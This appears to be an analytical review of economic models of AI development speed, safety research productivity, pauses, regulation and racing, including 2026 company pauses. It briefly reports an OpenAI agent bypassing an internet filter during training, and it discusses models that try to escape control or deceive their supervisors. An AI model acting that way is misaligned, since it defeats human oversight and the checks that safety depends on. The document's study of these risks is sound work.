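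Suppose people face a hazard of 0.2 percent a year for 50 years, then 0.4 percent a year for another 50, and are safe after that. The cumulative hazard H is 0.3, so the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent. If they progress twice as fast, each stage takes 25 years and the probability falls to 14 percent. If they stop in the first stage, they avoid the higher hazard but never reach safety, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 26 percent after 150 years and 63 percent after 500.

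Nobody knows whether the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that if it doesn't eventually fall towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make survival less likely. Faster progress can still shorten people's lives by bringing the catastrophe forward, as in Ord's example where the end comes sooner.

Catastrophe under stagnation is also certain only in the very long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from a well-known review of climate economics. At that rate, a stagnant world has a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe in the next century and lasts 1,000 years on average. A commenter in the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. That could easily be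 true for anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations. Like the other arguments against stagnation, the argument that it makes catastrophe certain has little bearing on a pause of a year or two.

### How speed changes each kind of risk

These dangers are state risk, which builds up over time. To cover transition risk too, which comes from developing or deploying something new, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time that a given advance takes, so

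total hazard from an advance ∝ speed^ζ × (1 / speed) = speed^(ζ − 1)

For example, an advance might take ten years at ordinary speed, with a hazard of 1 percent a year. The table shows the probability of catastrophe before the advance is complete.

| Response of the yearly hazard to speed | Half speed (20 years) | Ordinary speed (10 years) | Double speed (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: pure state risk (ζ = 0) | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
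| Proportional to speed (ζ = 1) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Proportional to the square of speed (ζ = 2) | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |

When ζ is 1, developing technology is like Russian roulette, where each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however long the player waits between pulls. Slowing down therefore does not lower transition risk, and a society can reduce it only by stopping for good, which means developing less technology in total. Jones's model of AI assumes that ζ is 1.

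Faster progress raises transition risk when ζ is above 1. ζ could be above 1 if developers who release systems twice as often also test each one less thoroughly, or if several unfamiliar systems interact. Nobody has measured ζ for AI.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies between standing still and going as fast as possible. Suppose ζ = 2 and, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.02 to H and transition risk contributes 0.18. The probability of catastrophe is then 18 percent. Slowing to a third of today's speed triples the state risk to 0.06 and cuts the transition risk to 0.06, which lowers the probability to 11 percent. Slowing further would raise the probability again. If the two contributions at today's speed were swapped, the safest speed would be three times today's.

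The growth rate that minimises risk can be positive and still be much lower than today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, overlooks this. It quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that the risk-minimising rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk, and concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

### Whether richer people buy enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other reason to favour growth is that people may spend more on safety as they get richer. In their main model, technology A sets the most that people could consume, and they keep a share x of it. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for a system that detects pandemics. Then

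consumption = A × x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If people do both, their consumption stays the same and the hazard halves. Progress makes this choice possible, even though every new technology is dangerous in itself.

A social planner with these options spends nothing on safety at first, so the hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, they value safety more relative to consumption, as in Jones's models, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists describe in environmental damage.

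People have some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough, which depends on the curvature of utility, η. When η is above 1, the long-run hazard is proportional to consumption^(1 − η). With η = 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples, which is fast enough. With log utility (η = 1), the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/time, so the yearly hazards add up to infinity and catastrophe is eventually certain.

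In their illustration, η is 1.5, growth is 2 percent and the hazard keeps rising for about 25 more years. The chance of survival is 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead today would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Losing one year at today's hazard would lower it by less than 0.07 points, so delay adds risk in this model, but very little for a single year.

When a planner sets safety spending, faster progress can reduce transition risk even if that risk grows more than proportionally with speed, because the planner responds to the higher hazard by spending more on safety. If β and η are both 2 and the planner has already begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates this effect because it treats all safety spending as if it were like monitoring wastewater for new diseases,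 which protects against every biological experiment under way at the time. Some safety spending, such as on protective equipment, has to be repeated for each laboratory.

The planner may also be much wiser than real governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. The hazard is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology stays at A = 1, the total hazard over time, H, is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance falls to 14 percent. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, survival is impossible. Stagnation is safest in this example because safety improves without growth.

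One comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, gives a reason to expect such a failure. Countries may spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they become, in which case wealth alone wouldn't reduce the hazard. The forum post *Summary* objects to an early version of the model, in which consumption drives the risk, and argues that the growth of technology is a more plausible cause of the worst dangers. The 2024 model addresses this objection by making the hazard rise with technology, but it still requires a planner who reacts.

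### From all technology to AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They say it doesn't cover bringing some technologies forward without the others. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes that they treat technology as one-dimensional. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan instead models a company that chooses between making AI more capable and making it safer.

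Most other progress, including work on vaccines, security and law, would continue during a pause in AI development. The danger from nuclear weapons would also continue, and people would wait longer for any protection that advanced AI might offer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning applies to that delayed protection, but a pause would also change the danger from AI itself, which could be much larger.

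Suppose existing dangers amount to a risk of 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch of transformative AI would end them all. A year's delay then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the launch has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, a year of safety work makes up for the delay by lowering that chance to about 9.9 percent. If AI would remove only half of the existing dangers, an even smaller reduction would be enough. Binder's rule is based on this trade-off, and on these numbers it favours waiting unless safety research barely reduces the launch risk.

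If the background hazard is much higher, the research would have to reduce AI risk by more for delay to lower the total risk. The biosecurity specialists in Clancy's data put the yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics at about 0.02 percent, so 0.1 percent a year for all existing dangers isn't obviously too low. But AI systems already in use may also be dangerous, and most pauses would leave them in use.

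### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan models both the danger of existing AI and the benefit of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The story begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is

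hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The current model poses a state risk, and each step poses a transition risk with ζ = 1. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

The main numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan treats the safer case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. He finds that a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which he calls the "fitted" productivity. Because he gets this figure by assuming that pausing works, the model isn't evidence that it does.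 The model is useful for working out what a regulator could promise if the group's judgments were right, or if research were less productive than they imply.

The regulator wants to promise that the total hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month, or roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in any month spent at that ceiling. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted.

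Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, even devoting all compute to safety for 30 months is not enough, and no rule can satisfy both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

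Under Gan's own plan, the company spends up to a year using all its compute for safety research, then develops its models along the path it would have taken without the delay. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the company can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research or to serve customers.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (fitted value = 1) | Can a rule keep both promises? | Five-year service value lost | Remaining risk at that productivity |
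|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety work first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety work first | 4.1% | 8% |

Service value is Gan's measure of what customers gain from the company's models. The last row is the cheapest plan of this kind at the fitted productivity. Both plans leave an 8 percent risk, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If the regulator prepares for a productivity of 0.69 and the fitted value is correct, the risk falls to 2 percent.

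The five-year figures make the losses look smaller than they would feel at the time. Under the 12-month plan, customers get nothing for 30 months, and even under the plan with the smaller loss, they lose about half of the first two years' value. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss under the more cautious plan would rise from 13 to 43 percent. Gan also leaves out the value of surviving, so these percentages don't show whether either plan is worthwhile.

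Some of the benefit doesn't require delay. In his companion paper, Gan lets the company move compute from customers to safety while capability research keeps its usual share. If customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise get during the 18 months, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent and every new model still arrives on time. Comparing a pause with business as usual would wrongly attribute this part of the gain to the pause.

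### When a pause backfires

A pause can raise the risk in Gan's model if it comes late or produces too little knowledge. The first month of a pause is worth

monthly safety knowledge × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

At the start, the current model is fairly safe and most of the hazard is still ahead, so a month's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points with the fitted productivity. By month 16, the model in use is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so a pause at the usual level of safety research raises that probability.

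This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, which relies on safety research speeding up once advanced systems exist. In Gan's model, starting at once is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting until month 9 is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models improve, and even then it lowers the final risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. A much larger jump in productivity could make a late start more valuable.

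If safety research achieves nothing, some proposed rules raise the total risk. One would reserve 25 percent of compute for safety and leave only 7.7 percent for capability research. This would lengthen the 18-month period to 30 months, and the extra time with dangerous models would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule would make researchers use older AI models to develop new ones. This would slow progress in the final months, when the models are most dangerous, and raise the probability by 16.8 percentage points.

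In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This sudden catch-up, which many people fear and call an overhang, helps in the model because transition risk is proportional to speed. If ζ were well above 1, the same burst of progress could make the pause harmful. Whether an early pause helps may therefore depend on ζ, even if everyone agrees about how well safety research works.

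### Speed limits and races

Regulators will learn more about AI's dangers over time, so a speed they set in advance may prove wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. The company and the regulator learn partly by scaling the technology up and partly by waiting. Scaling up can't be undone, so it is useful to wait and see whether bad news arrives before scaling up further.

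Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence comes in. The company may know things the regulator doesn't, but it can use this knowledge only to go slower than the cap. It would do so when it expected bad news, and since it is keener on the technology than society is, society would want the same caution. They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

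The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. But the cap is the path the regulator would choose if it ran the company. To calculate it, the regulator needs to know how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly waiting would reveal or reduce the harm. The theorem supports a cap over a tax, but it doesn't show whether the cap for AI should be high, low or zero this year.

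Koh and Sanguanmoo model one company and one regulator, but in a race nobody chooses the overall speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that moves staff from safety to speed improves its own chance of winning, while everyone shares the added danger. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

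There is also a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. No firm can avoid the danger by dropping out, because another may build AGI anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A regulator that restricts computing power to slow a race could therefore increase the danger in some markets and reduce it in others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitments between firms or a cautious public competitor improve welfare in some cases.

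Races between firms weaken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth, because firms that ignore part of the danger won't spend as much on safety as a planner would. They also weaken the case for one firm pausing alone, since a less careful rival may take the lead.

### The proposals and pauses of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Gan reports that Amodei thinks this could provide another year or two for testing models, studying what happens inside them and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also thinks researchers working with current models can make much faster progress on safety than they could a few years ago. If so, an extra month would allow more safety progress now than it would have then.

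The AI Futures Project's more specific proposals include a temporary halt to capability research, minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety work, a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research, and a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If all compute went to serving customers during a halt, little of the added time would be used for safety. Amodei's argument supports moving the freed compute to safety research instead.

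One objection is that rivals may not wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead, less than the year at the low end of what Amodei hopes for. A longer delay would need the rival's cooperation, which Amodei also calls for. Even with cooperation, a year or two might be too short. When the regulator in Gan's model slows the company as much as necessary to enforce the ceiling, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A year or two is therefore enough only if safety research is at least about half as productive as the fitted value.

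Other critics deny that the industry needs to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. Companies can delay releases on their own, but if the racing models are right, they will do so less often than would be best for society, because a company that waits bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit.

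Two companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after security incidents involving their AI systems. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

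These pauses show that leading companies can stop valuable work for a few weeks without a law or a treaty. They are weak evidence about a year-long pause, because they were short and partial and the companies mainly needed the time to fix known weaknesses. On 20 September, three weeks after OpenAI's largest run resumed, one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI paused more of its work that month. The August pause may still have prevented other failures, so we can't judge what it achieved without knowing how much the risk fell.

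### How much risk a month of research removes

Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, yet the results of his formula depend heavily on it. The next table applies the formula to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a much less alarming case than Gan's own. The company pauses for a year at the start while doing its usual amount of safety research, then continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

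| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Risk after a year's pause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (the fitted value) | 3.8% | −6.2 points |
| 0.86% (a tenth as productive) | 9.2% | −0.75 points |
| 0.43% (a twentieth as productive) | 9.7% | −0.29 points |
| None | 10.2% | +0.19 points |

With log utility and a 10 percent starting risk, the earlier calculation found that a year's delay breaks even if it cuts risk by 0.19 percentage points when AI raises growth to 5 percent, or by 0.60 points when AI raises growth to 20 percent. A tenth of the fitted research productivity is enough to justify the pause on both growth paths, but a twentieth is enough only on the slower one. If research achieves nothing, the pause loses income and adds risk. People who agree about the growth path, the starting risk and the value of life can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about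 research productivity, and there is currently little evidence to settle that disagreement.

Companies could start to narrow the range by running the same tests before and after a fixed amount of safety work and counting how often their models try to escape control or deceive the people supervising them. Fewer failures wouldn't translate directly into a lower chance of catastrophe, because the most dangerous behaviour may not appear in any test. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests on stronger models to see whether the same safety methods still work. If half of what they learn stops applying as models improve, Gan's plan of doing safety research first can't fulfil both promises within 12 months of delay, even at the fitted productivity.
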